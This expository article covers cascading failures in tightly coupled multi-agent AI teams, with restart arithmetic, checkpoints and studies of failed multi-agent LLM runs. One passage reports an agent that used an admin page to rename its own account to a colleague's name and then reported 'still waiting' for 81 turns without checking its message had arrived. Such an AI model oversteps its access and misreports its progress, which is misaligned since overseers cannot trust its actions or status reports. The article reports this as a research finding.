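# Cascading failures in tightly coordinated multi-agent teams

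## Tightly coordinated teams and what a full restart means

A tightly coordinated multi-agent team is a group of AI agents, robots or computing processes that advance together, where each step needs contributions from several or all members. Such teams appear in video games, robotics, software projects shared by several language models, and the training of large AI models. Coordination lets a team do things that no member could do alone, but it also makes the team fragile. If one member stops, the others may have nothing useful to do. A common repair, the full restart, sends every member back to an earlier point, including those that were working properly.

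Suppose four agents in a mining game have to strike the same block of ore within the same second. They spend ten minutes fetching tools, crossing the map and agreeing on a moment. Three of them then strike on time, but the fourth has lost its connection to the language model that runs it and does nothing. The block does not break, so the team earns no ore, and the three agents that struck cannot make up for the missing blow. If the game then sends everyone back to the entrance, the team loses forty agent-minutes of work because of a fault in one member.

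The four miners are imaginary, but some real games have similar rules. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes ALEM, a test world for teams of three. Its "synchronous" mining tasks require a set number of agents to act on the same block in the same time step. The "hard" tasks give no reward without the joint action, as in the miners' case, while the "soft" ones let an agent try alone for a smaller reward.

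### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a team member that senses, decides and acts on its own. It may be a robot, a learned game player or a language model with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model kind as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The loop matters for recovery because an agent that has repeated it two hundred times has learned things that will be lost with the agent unless they have been saved.

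Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. The harness is the ordinary software underneath, which runs the agents, passes their messages and ends the run. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) uses "harness" in this sense, with one harness around a whole team, while Reid and colleagues use it more narrowly for the software that runs a single agent's loop. The distinction between orchestrator and harness matters when something breaks, because an orchestrator is itself an agent and can fail like any other. A harness does not depend on a model's judgement, so it can often detect a dead process and restart it when no agent can.

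A synchronised step is one that the team completes only when every required agent has done its part. A barrier is a point where agents wait until all the required ones have arrived. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds something close to a barrier into a system for playing team games. One language model writes a list of actions for each player, which can include an instruction to wait until a certain teammate has reached a certain milestone. Only the agent with that instruction waits, while the others continue through their lists. A barrier for the whole team would be equivalent to giving every agent an instruction to wait for all the others.

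Many teams have no common step. In *Aligning AI Teams*, every agent has its own queue of tasks and messages, and an idle agent wakes when something new arrives. If one agent stops sending messages, its teammates can carry on until they need something that only that agent could have sent, which may take a long time or never happen.

### What makes coupling tight

Slack is the delay a team can absorb before a step or the whole task fails. The miners had less than a second of slack. A team that expects to finish a report on Wednesday and must deliver it on Friday has two days.

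Two agents' actions are tightly coupled when one depends on the other, little or no time may pass between them, and no other agent can stand in if one is missing. ALEM grades its tasks by how much time may pass between dependent actions, from zero upwards.

Tight timing and the lack of a replacement don't always occur together. Two robots that carry a sheet of glass must lift at the same instant, but if one breaks down before the lift and a third robot is idle next to them, the breakdown delays the lift by only a minute. An agent that alone holds the password to a database has no substitute, but if nobody needs the data until next week, the team has time to restore the agent. A team is in real trouble when it has neither time nor a replacement.

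Some substitutes are also less reliable than others. Any agent in ALEM may attempt an action that belongs to another agent's speciality, but the success rate for non-specialists ranges from 70% on the easiest of the three settings that Tessera and colleagues tested to 10% on the hardest. A 10% success rate may be enough when the team has time to keep trying, but it is of little use when a step allows only one attempt. A team can therefore be tightly coupled even if every member has a nominal substitute.

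The term "tight coupling" came into accident research with sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow borrowed it from mechanics, where it means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so that whatever happens in one directly affects the other. In a tightly coupled plant, processes cannot wait until someone attends to them. The steps come in a fixed order, only one route leads to the goal, and there are few spare supplies, equipment or people. Buffers and substitutes have to be designed in, because the people on the spot will rarely be able to improvise them. Three Mile Island was an exception, as two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a reactor core kept the coolant moving. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

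Perrow usually contrasts tightly coupled systems with loosely coupled organisations. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a university, which can replace an absent teacher, rearrange its courses, and delay or retract a mistaken decision. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, defines tight coupling by time alone. A process is tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain time once begun. By that standard, many parts of health care are complex, but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

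The "normal accident" of the title also requires what Perrow called interactive complexity, meaning that small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw. Failures can cascade through synchronised teams without it. Perrow's entry describes a dam as simple to understand yet tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings down others. Likewise, anyone watching the miners can see what went wrong, but by then it is too late to act. Perrow also observed that tight coupling pushes decisions towards the centre, where someone can see the whole system and act fast. An orchestrator fits that description, but it adds one more agent on which everybody depends.

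Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have very few accidents even though they are complex and tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that these systems are safe because they have slack, such as ample distance between aircraft, and so are not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

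### Crashes, stragglers and silent failures

An agent crashes when it stops acting and sends nothing more, for example because a robot's battery dies, a process runs out of memory, or a model service cuts the connection. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as an outage of a shared model service, disables several agents at once. Spare agents that run on the same service don't protect against this kind of failure.

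A straggler is an agent that still works but is much slower than the rest. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave coding jobs of twenty subtasks to teams of up to five language-model agents and measured how far the slowest agent in each round lagged behind the average. With subtasks assigned in advance, the median lag was 2.64 seconds. It was 1.73 seconds on jobs made up mostly of independent subtasks, and 3.91 seconds on jobs where half of the subtasks formed a chain, each waiting on the one before. Whether a slow agent counts as a failed one depends on how much delay the team can tolerate. A lag of a few seconds hardly matters in a coding job, but it would have made the miners fail.

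The third kind, silent failure, gives no immediate signal, so the team carries on. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded incidents in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. Over eight weeks, 22 incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated indicators stayed green. Roughly 70% of the silent failures were discovered when a person looked at the output and noticed a problem. Wu collected only incidents with a silent phase, so the record cannot be used to estimate what share of all failures are silent. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, puts "silent semantic failures" at about 75% of the failures in its runs. That figure is uncertain because the language models judging the runs disagreed about how to classify individual cases. It also covers wrong results in general, not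 only those that follow from the loss of an agent.

### Cascades through waiting and through wrong content

A cascade is a chain in which one agent's failure causes others to fail or stop. In a synchronised team, the obvious way for a failure to spread is through waiting. If one agent crashes, the others wait for it at the synchronisation barrier, and any agents that need their output have to wait too. The waiting agents have made no mistakes, and their work so far is still good.

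You et al. check for one form of this. In every frame of the game, their software maps which agent is waiting for which and looks for a deadlock, a closed circle such as A waiting for B while B waits for A. If it finds one, the system requests a new plan. But a crashed teammate isn't waiting for anyone, so it creates no circle and this check would miss it. The others would keep waiting until some other rule ended the wait or time ran out.

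A cascade can also spread through wrong content, when agents accept a bad output and build on it. In one of Wu's incidents, a request returned an error page instead of data, and a logging bug stored the page in a cache. A language model later in the chain read the error text and wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The system delivered this analysis to its user as a routine digest. If the job had stalled instead, the user would have received no digest that day and might have asked why.

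The two kinds of cascade need nearly opposite repairs. After a cascade through waiting, the surviving agents' work is worth keeping, but after a cascade through wrong content, keeping that work also keeps the error. Anyone recovering a team from the loss of an agent therefore needs to find out early whether the other agents stopped when it did or kept working with what it left behind.

### Checkpoints and restarts

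A checkpoint is a saved state from which work can resume. A robot's checkpoint might include its position and a list of finished jobs, while a language-model agent's might include the conversation so far, the files it has changed and the messages it hasn't answered yet.

The saved states of a team's agents have to be consistent with each other, so saving each agent separately is not enough. The states are consistent if every message that one agent has received is recorded as sent by another. Suppose the harness saves agent A at 10:00, A sends agent B a list of parts at 10:02, and the harness saves B at 10:05. If the harness restores both after a failure, B works from a list that A has no record of writing, and A may well write a different one.

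A full restart stops every agent and returns them all to the start or to a shared checkpoint. The amount of work lost depends heavily on whether there is a checkpoint and how old it is. If the last checkpoint is five minutes old, each agent loses five minutes of work plus the time it takes to resume, but if there is no checkpoint, each agent loses all its work. A partial restart brings back only the failed agent, or the few that depend on it, while the others keep their work. For the miners, a full restart sends all four agents back to the entrance, while a partial restart lets three wait by the ore as the fourth reconnects, if the game allows it. In some software, developers set a rule in advance that determines which kind of restart to use.

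### A team of ten

The arithmetic from here on uses an imaginary team of ten agents, each of which fails on average once in 20 hours of running. The team's job takes four hours if nothing goes wrong and needs all ten agents throughout. Restarting after a failure takes six minutes.

A failure here means a crash. Agents crash once every 20 hours on average, but the timing varies, so one agent may crash in its first ten minutes while another runs for three days. The six minutes cover only the time it takes to get the team running again. They don't include any work lost in the restart, which depends on whether the team keeps checkpoints and how old the last one is. We also assume at first that the agents fail independently, so a crash in one doesn't make a crash in another more likely. Real teams often share a model service, and an outage there would break that assumption.

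## How depending on every agent multiplies the risk of failure

Each agent in the example team crashes once in 20 hours on average, so its failure rate, r, is 1/20 per hour. If the rate never changes, the chance that one agent survives a job of W hours is exp(−rW), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rW. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) calls this the exponential failure law and gives electronic equipment in its "useful life period" as an example. For the four-hour job, the chance of survival is exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

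The team needs all ten agents. If they fail independently, their chances multiply, so for n agents:

chance of finishing without a failure = exp(−nrW)

For ten agents, the chance of finishing the job is exp(−2), or 13.5%, even though each agent alone would finish it about four times in five. To give the team a 90% chance, each agent would have to average about 380 hours between crashes instead of 20.

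The same result follows from adding up the failure rates. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) explains that the average time to the first failure is half as long with two processors as with one. With ten agents it is a tenth as long, so the example team loses an agent every two hours. In *Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs*, Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues therefore treat all the processors of a tightly coupled job as one large processor that fails more often. In *When Amdahl Meets Young/Daly*, Cavelan, Li and colleagues (2017) calculate that a machine with 100,000 nodes has a failure about every nine hours, even if each node fails only once in a century.

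### The cost of starting over

Suppose now that every failure sends the whole team back to the start, and that getting it running again takes R hours (0.1 in the example). Each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−nrW), so the team needs exp(nrW) attempts on average, and all but the last of them fail. That makes exp(nrW) − 1 failures. Failures arrive at a rate of nr per hour of running, so the team runs for 1/(nr) hours per failure on average, and each failure adds a restart of R hours. Multiplying the two gives:

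expected completion time = (1/(nr) + R) × (exp(nrW) − 1)

The running time in this formula includes the final, successful attempt. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general version that allows for checkpoints, delays in noticing a failure, and further failures during recovery. Without these three, it reduces to the formula above.

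| Agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of failures | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.2 | 4.5 hours |
| 10 | 13.5% | 6.4 | 13.4 hours |
| 20 | 1.8% | 53.6 | 59 hours |

The growth is exponential because each extra agent multiplies the number of attempts by the same factor, exp(0.2) or about 1.22. Ten extra agents multiply it by 7.4. Larger teams fail sooner, with failed attempts averaging 82 minutes for ten agents and 56 minutes for twenty, but the time this saves is small compared with the increase in attempts. Thirty agents would need about 308 hours, or nearly 13 days, for a job that takes four hours when nothing goes wrong.

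Many teams move in discrete steps. *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe* (Wang and Lu, 2026) gives the matching formula for this case. If each step has probability q of losing everything, and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of steps is (1 − p)/(qp). With one-minute steps, the ten-agent team has a 1 in 120 chance of failure per step and needs about 774 minutes (12.9 hours) on average, excluding restart time.

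Wang and Lu also show that when success is rare, the total time roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the average poorly predicts how long any single run will take. Half of the twenty-agent team's runs would finish within about 42 hours, but one in eight would take more than 118 hours.

Uncertainty about the length of the job makes matters worse. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) calls repeating the same job from the beginning RESTART, as opposed to RESUME, which continues from where work stopped, and REPLACE, which starts a different job. Under RESTART, the expected time can be infinite. Suppose the job still averages four hours but its length follows an exponential distribution, so that a few jobs are very long. One agent would then need 5 hours on average and four agents about 20. With five or more, the team would still finish every job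 eventually, but the rare long ones would take so many attempts that the average would be infinite.

### When the assumptions are false

These results assume that agents fail independently and at a constant rate, that nothing fails during a restart, and that adding agents doesn't change the length of the job.

Shared causes of failure help a team that needs every agent, provided each agent still crashes once in 20 hours. If all ten agents always crashed together, the team would fail no more often than one agent and would have an 82% chance of finishing. If half of each agent's crashes came from a shared outage and half were independent, the chance would be 33%, and the average completion time would fall from 13.4 to 7.5 hours. The benefit disappears if the outages add to the existing crashes or take much longer to repair.

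A constant failure rate is a questionable assumption for computers. Bougeret and colleagues cite studies of real systems in which a machine becomes less likely to fail the longer it has run. The failure times were fitted with Weibull distributions, which have a "shape" of 1 for a constant rate and less than 1 for a falling one. The fitted shapes were between 0.33 and 0.78. With a falling rate, rebooting every machine after a failure puts them all back into their riskiest period. If the example agents had a shape of 0.7 and the same 20-hour average, a team of ten fresh agents would have only a 2.2% chance of lasting four hours. The team would fail every 45 minutes on average if every agent restarted after each failure, but every two hours if only the crashed agent did.

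The evidence on failure rates for language-model agents concerns mistakes more than crashes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the rate falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that the usual data, success rates on tasks of different lengths, cannot support that conclusion. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the remaining attempts are mostly at easy ones. The overall failure rate then falls even if the rate within every task is constant.

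Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. The model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. When the chain was 24 steps long, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a chain of 48, it got them right in only 573. In a follow-up experiment, longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. A failure rate measured on short jobs may therefore underestimate the rate on long ones, at least where mistakes count as failures.

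Failures during a restart matter little when restarts are short. Including them, using Aupy and colleagues' formula, adds about one minute to the example team's average of 13.4 hours. If restarting took an hour instead of six minutes, the average would be 19.2 hours without such failures and 21.1 hours with them.

The assumption about job length matters most when people add agents to finish sooner. If the work divides perfectly, twice as many agents need half the time, so nrW stays the same and the chance of success doesn't fall. But most jobs have some part that can't be divided. Suppose the example job consists of 20 hours of work that the team can divide and two hours that it can't. If none crashes, ten agents need four hours, as before, and twenty need three. Any agent's crash still restarts the whole job. On average, the job would take one agent 40 hours, eight agents 13.1, ten agents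 13.4 and twenty agents 21, so adding agents beyond eight makes it slower.

Checkpoints change the best team size, but Cavelan and colleagues found that an optimum still exists and that it grows slowly as processors become more reliable. If each processor fails 16 times less often, the best number of processors only doubles when the time a checkpoint takes grows in proportion to the number of processors, and rises about 2.5 times when that time stays below a fixed limit.

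### Each step takes as long as its slowest agent

Agents that never crash can still hold a team back. At a barrier, everyone waits for the last arrival, so the length of a step is the maximum of n individual times. Suppose each agent's part takes a random time that averages one minute and follows an exponential distribution. With ten agents working, the first to finish takes a tenth of a minute on average. Nine remain, so the next takes a further ninth of a minute, and so on until the last agent, which needs another full minute. The expected length of the step is:

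1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 2.93 minutes

The slowest agent takes an average of 3.60 minutes to finish in a team of twenty and 5.19 minutes in a team of a hundred. This grows far more slowly than the time lost to full restarts, and only the variable part of each agent's time contributes to the growth. If each agent needs a fixed 50 seconds plus a random time averaging ten seconds, a ten-agent step takes 79 seconds on average.

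Frequent barriers also prevent each agent's fast and slow steps from averaging out. Over 100 of the one-minute steps, each agent has about 100 minutes of work, and without barriers the slowest of the ten would finish in a little under two hours. With a barrier after every step, the team needs nearly five hours, because it waits for the slowest agent at each step, which can be a different agent each time.

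Large teams suffer more if very long delays are fairly common. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) compares exponential delays with Pareto delays, which have a "heavy tail" of extreme values. The expected longest of n delays grows with the logarithm of n for exponential delays, but with n to the power 1/α for Pareto delays, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2 and the same one-minute average, the slowest of ten agents takes 2.8 minutes, no worse than with exponential delays. The slowest of a thousand takes 28 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes for exponential delays.

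These figures assume that delays are independent. *High Throughput Synchronous Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) points out that processors in the same machine often slow down together because they share its connections. When agents are slow at the same time, the slowest is closer to the average, and the agents spend less time waiting at the barrier than the formula predicts.

A persistent straggler makes the length of a round easier to calculate. In *Asynchronous, Generation-Free ABC* (2026), one of 16 workers running statistical simulations had a permanent delay. When the delay was half a second or longer, that worker's time predicted the length of each round to within 0.5%. With a two-second delay, the 16 workers together completed about eight simulations per second, although each simulation took about four milliseconds to compute. Without a serious straggler, the prediction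 failed because the synchronization barrier itself added about 0.3 seconds.

That overhead depends on the software. In Spark, a common system for processing data on many machines, tasks at a barrier check once a second whether the others have arrived. According to *Performance and Stability of Barrier Mode Parallel Systems* (2025), every task except possibly the last therefore waits up to a second longer than necessary. That extra wait would be noticeable next to the lags of a few seconds that Mieczkowski and colleagues measured in coding teams.

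### Which agents the team cannot do without

The example team needs all ten agents, but in many real teams some agents are indispensable and others only improve the result. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) tested this on a system that answers questions from public datasets. An orchestrator runs four specialists in order: one clarifies the question, one finds a dataset, one analyses it and one writes the report. The researchers removed one specialist at a time and left the orchestrator to compensate. They used five language models and 50 questions, and another model compared unlabelled reports from the full and reduced teams.

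The system often produced no meaningful output when it lacked the agent that finds data or the one that analyses it. It still answered without the agent that clarifies the question or the one that writes the report, but with less detail or weaker logic. Montazeri and colleagues counted 243 to 280 complete failures from the judging model's explanations, but it isn't clear what they counted, since five models and 50 questions make only 250 runs per removal. Removing the analysis agent also can't have ended the task every time. With GPT-4o Mini, the full team won on factual consistency in only 42% of comparisons with the team that had no analysis agent, which would be unlikely if the smaller team had usually produced nothing.

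The underlying model also affects which agents are indispensable. There are no results for Grok 3 Mini without the report writer, and Montazeri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could not produce a report by itself. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) describes a five-agent team in which similar roles were less critical. The full team scored 4.52 out of 5 for quality on 205 tests. The score fell by 1.14 points without the data-analysis agent, but by only 0.02 without the two agents that suggested follow-up questions and set up charts. Functional accuracy stayed at 95.3% in every version, so even the analysis agent was not indispensable.

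A dependency graph can identify the likely indispensable agents before anything breaks. For each piece of work, the graph has a node, arrows to the later pieces that need it, and a list of the agents that can produce it. A team can test an agent by deleting it from every list and checking each piece of work in order from the start. A piece is possible if everything it needs is possible and at least one remaining agent can produce it. If the final result becomes impossible, the agent is indispensable.

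PublicAgent's official sequence runs through all four specialists, so all four are indispensable in a graph of that sequence. The experiment suggests that the search for data can also start from the user's original question, and that the orchestrator can write a report itself. With those two routes added to the graph, only the data finder, the analyst and the orchestrator remain indispensable. Montazeri and colleagues never removed the orchestrator, but it counts as indispensable because every route passes through it.

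Deleting agents one at a time can miss how much a team depends on a pair that share a role. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an office-work team in which two agents had the same role and the second added nothing to the full team's results. Each looks useless while the other is present, but losing both could stop the work, so deleting pairs from the graph is also worthwhile.

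Lu and colleagues also found that asking a language model to predict how a team would perform without one of its agents is a poor substitute for removing the agent and rerunning the team. In a Minecraft-based planning test, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model expected the reduced team to succeed when it failed. Removing agents identified the critical members, such as the orchestrator or the only programmer. It also sometimes revealed agents that harmed the team's performance. Taking one agent out of the office team raised its success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut its use of text tokens by 26.5%.

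In the full-restart calculation, n should count only the agents whose loss stops the job. If only three of the ten example agents were indispensable and the team carried on without any others that crashed, its chance of finishing without a restart would rise from 13.5% to 55%. The average completion time would fall from 13.4 hours to 5.6, though some results might be worse.

The number of agents a team depends on can also change during a job. PublicAgent needs its data finder at the beginning, but once the analyst has a suitable dataset, the data finder could crash without stopping the work, unless the orchestrator sends the team back to look for another dataset. Removal experiments don't show this, because they leave the agent out from the start.

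## How one agent's failure reaches the others

When an agent crashes, the damage to its teammates depends on what they were expecting from it, what it left unfinished and which services they all share. A failure can spread by five routes, and may take several at once.

### Waiting for a message that never comes

Suppose the ten agents in the example team form a chain in which each passes its output to the next, and the third one crashes. The fourth finishes the work it already has and then waits. It gets no error, because it can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one when neither sends anything. The fifth soon runs out of work too, then the sixth, until seven healthy agents are idle. Milind Tambe's simulated helicopter teams of the 1990s got stuck this way when a scout crashed and the others waited for its report.

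*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent in a simulated software company that spent most of a 22-minute run waiting. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It opened the chat system's administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and sent the question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply, without ever checking whether its message had reached the right person. No agent had crashed, but the wait was the same as if Turner had.

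A language-model agent waiting for a missing teammate also uses tokens each turn it checks for a reply, so it may exhaust its budget before the teammate returns.

### Carrying on with missing or stale input

Some agents act without waiting for new data from the others. If a pricing agent crashes on Tuesday, an ordering agent may keep reading Monday's prices from a shared file and place orders at the wrong cost.

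Language models are prone to passing on another agent's failure because they can produce something plausible from almost any input. Ordinary software that expects twelve fields will often stop when it receives nine, but a language model may write its report from the nine. In ten of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its group a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the group answered anyway.

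### Overloading the survivors and shared services

An agent's crash increases the load on the other agents if they take over its work. If n agents share the work equally and k crash, each survivor's load becomes n/(n − k) times what it was. In a team of ten, one crash adds 11% to each survivor's load, two add 25%, and five double it. A team whose agents can handle 20% more than their usual load can keep up after one crash but falls behind after two. If overloaded agents are also more likely to crash, each loss makes the next one more likely.

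An agent can also successfully take over work from failed teammates. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents built web applications. In one log, an agent reported that an error from the model provider had crashed its three teammates (a common-cause failure) and that it had taken over the remaining user interface work. Two of the three had already finished parts that it could use. The run scored 97 out of 100, the best result for that application.

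Surviving agents can also overwhelm a shared service by retrying their requests. Suppose an agent's main loop attempts a request three times, the software library underneath makes three attempts for each of those, and a gateway makes three for each of the library's attempts. One request then becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts, as the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) calculates. Ten agents that each need one answer would send 270 requests to an already overloaded service. If each layer makes three more attempts after the first, one request becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts.

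AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends that agents retry only after errors that are likely to be temporary. It also recommends that they wait longer after each failed attempt, vary the wait at random so that they don't all retry at once, and stop after a set number of retries. Not every deployed system sets such a limit. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents with language-model agents that includes unbounded retries.

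When a language model retries a request, the receiver may also do the same job twice. Ordinary software can give each request an identifier, so that the receiver recognises a repeat and ignores it. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request anew each time, and the new wording may produce a different identifier.

### Half-finished work and abandoned locks

An agent that crashes in the middle of a change leaves it unfinished. Many systems use locks to keep other agents away from a file while one agent edits it. If that agent crashes before releasing the lock, the others wait for a release that never comes. Without a lock, they may read a partly edited file whose contents are inconsistent. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites reports of both problems, contention for locks and conflicting or outdated data, among agents that share a database.

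Task lists can cause the same problem. In one team design that Ren and colleagues tested, four identical agents take tasks from a shared list, and the first to claim a task owns it until releasing it. The study doesn't describe a crash under this rule, but a crashed agent would keep its claim unless the harness withdrew it.

In the study, teams using GLM-5.2, the slowest of the main models, often hit the 90-minute limit in their first round. In the applications they left in the shared codebase, the code for answering some requests was incomplete or missing, and the next round had to start from there. If the agents had crashed at that point instead, they would have left the same files.

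Restarting the agent doesn't repair this kind of damage, because the file or record is outside the agent. The account that the waiting agent renamed "Alex Turner" still had that name at the end of the run, and restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the name back.

### Losing the orchestrator

If the orchestrator crashes, the workers finish their current tasks and then have nowhere to send their results. When the harness detects that the main loop has ended, it can report an error, restart the orchestrator or return whatever results exist.

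A multi-agent system can also return an answer that none of its agents produced. Wang and colleagues repeatedly found this in logs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator regularly sends its model a request to update a progress ledger. In many runs, the model provider's content filter rejected that request and the orchestrator crashed. The script running the experiment then printed a final answer anyway.

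A plain text search found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One failures (45%) in Who&When, a public collection of failed runs. In 25 of the 26, the script had supplied an answer. The crash appeared in none of the collection's 126 failures from another system, CaptainAgent. Since the collection contains only failures, we can't infer from the 45% how often a content filter stops an orchestrator in general.

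Human annotators had already named the agent responsible for each failure in Who&When. In the 25 runs with an answer from the script, they blamed the orchestrator four times and another agent, usually the web surfer, 21 times. They may have been right about an earlier mistake, because the closer analysis recorded the crash as a second, separate fault in eight runs. But anyone who relied on these labels would blame the web surfer for many runs in which the orchestrator had crashed.

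### Would restoring an agent's state have helped?

The text search was part of a wider study of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, with 88 runs taken from Who&When and seven from a second public collection. Anthropic's language model Claude read each log in full and completed a 38-field form, which covered where the first fault entered, how it spread, whether anyone noticed it and what could have stopped it. No human filled in the same form, so it is hard to say how reliable the records are. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared Claude's starting point for each Who&When failure with the step that human annotators had called decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 52 of the 88 runs. Claude chose an earlier step than the humans in 37 runs and a later one in 11.

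The first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Usually the team made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief. This is partly because the collection includes only failed runs, and a team that fully repaired a fault would probably have succeeded.

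Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had contaminated state shared with other agents. Nobody reran the teams to test these judgements.

Checkpoints did worse by another measure, Claude's list of every safeguard that would have both detected the fault and reached the affected state. They appeared on that list in only one run. A checkpoint gives the team an earlier state to restore, but something else has to detect the fault and choose a checkpoint from before it occurred.

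These proportions are a poor guide to recovery from crashes. About two-thirds of the first faults were wrong decisions or invented facts, which a restored agent may well repeat. A dead battery or lost connection leaves the agent's earlier work sound, so restoring a recent checkpoint should help more often. The content-filter crashes are an exception, because a restored orchestrator would probably send the same text to the same filter.

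### What happens when a message goes missing

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how far a communication failure spreads. The researchers let teams of language-model agents work normally up to a chosen point, then dropped, delayed or altered a message. The study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks involving an online shop, shop website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work in a simulated company. The teams used the models DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

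They also used three layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner gives the task to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat layout is the same, except that the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the task to the worker, then checks the worker's evidence and decides.

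Zhou and colleagues introduced faults at three points: the request that tells the worker what to do, the observation returned by a tool or website, and the handover of the worker's evidence. They left the first message intact because without it the team might never start. The main experiment had 18,900 planned runs, some without faults. The rest had either a lost request or one of five faults at the handover: a lost message, a missed deadline, missing parts, altered content, or an old message in place of the new one.

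The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those failed. Teams with a flat layout still completed the task in 53.0% of their faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

Nearly all of that gap arose at the handover. When the handover message was lost, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's and 66.6 points higher than the hierarchical layout's. When the message's content was altered, those leads were 42.3 and 41.3 points. The flat layout's lead was at most 0.5 points when a request was lost and at most 0.7 points when an observation was lost.

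A fault at the handover strikes after the worker has produced its evidence. It blocks one path to the deciding agent, but the flat layout sends an undamaged copy by another. If the request to the worker is lost instead, the worker has no evidence to send by either path. A lost observation has the same effect unless the worker can look again. Five of the six faults in the main experiment struck the handover, so the 53% depends heavily on that choice of faults. If most of them had struck the request, the three layouts would have looked almost equally fragile.

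The website-administration tasks show how much a second look can help. These are the success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash after a lost message, on tasks that it completed when nothing went wrong:

| Layout | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker reads web pages in a loop, so it often gets another chance to see what it missed. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation. In 82, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. The loop had ended by the handover, and no agent looked anything up again in the 110 matching runs with a lost handover. On the forum, software and office tasks, no team recovered from a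 lost request or observation in any layout.

The agents in this experiment kept running when their messages were lost. A crashed worker could not have looked again, so a crash would probably do more damage than a lost observation did here. If the verifier crashed after the worker had produced its evidence, the team might still complete the task through the flat layout's second path.

### Which lost messages go unnoticed

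Zhou and colleagues had complete records of detection for 8,335 failures, of which 1,722 were silent, or 20.7%. Messages that vanished completely were rarely the cause:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Message with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost handover or missed deadline | 0% |

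A crash that leaves an obvious gap is fairly easy to notice. The team is in more danger if the lost agent's last message arrives incomplete but still readable.

Some of the silent failures reflect a strict definition of success. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team then gave the expected answer, but the run still counted as a failure because the evidence was missing.

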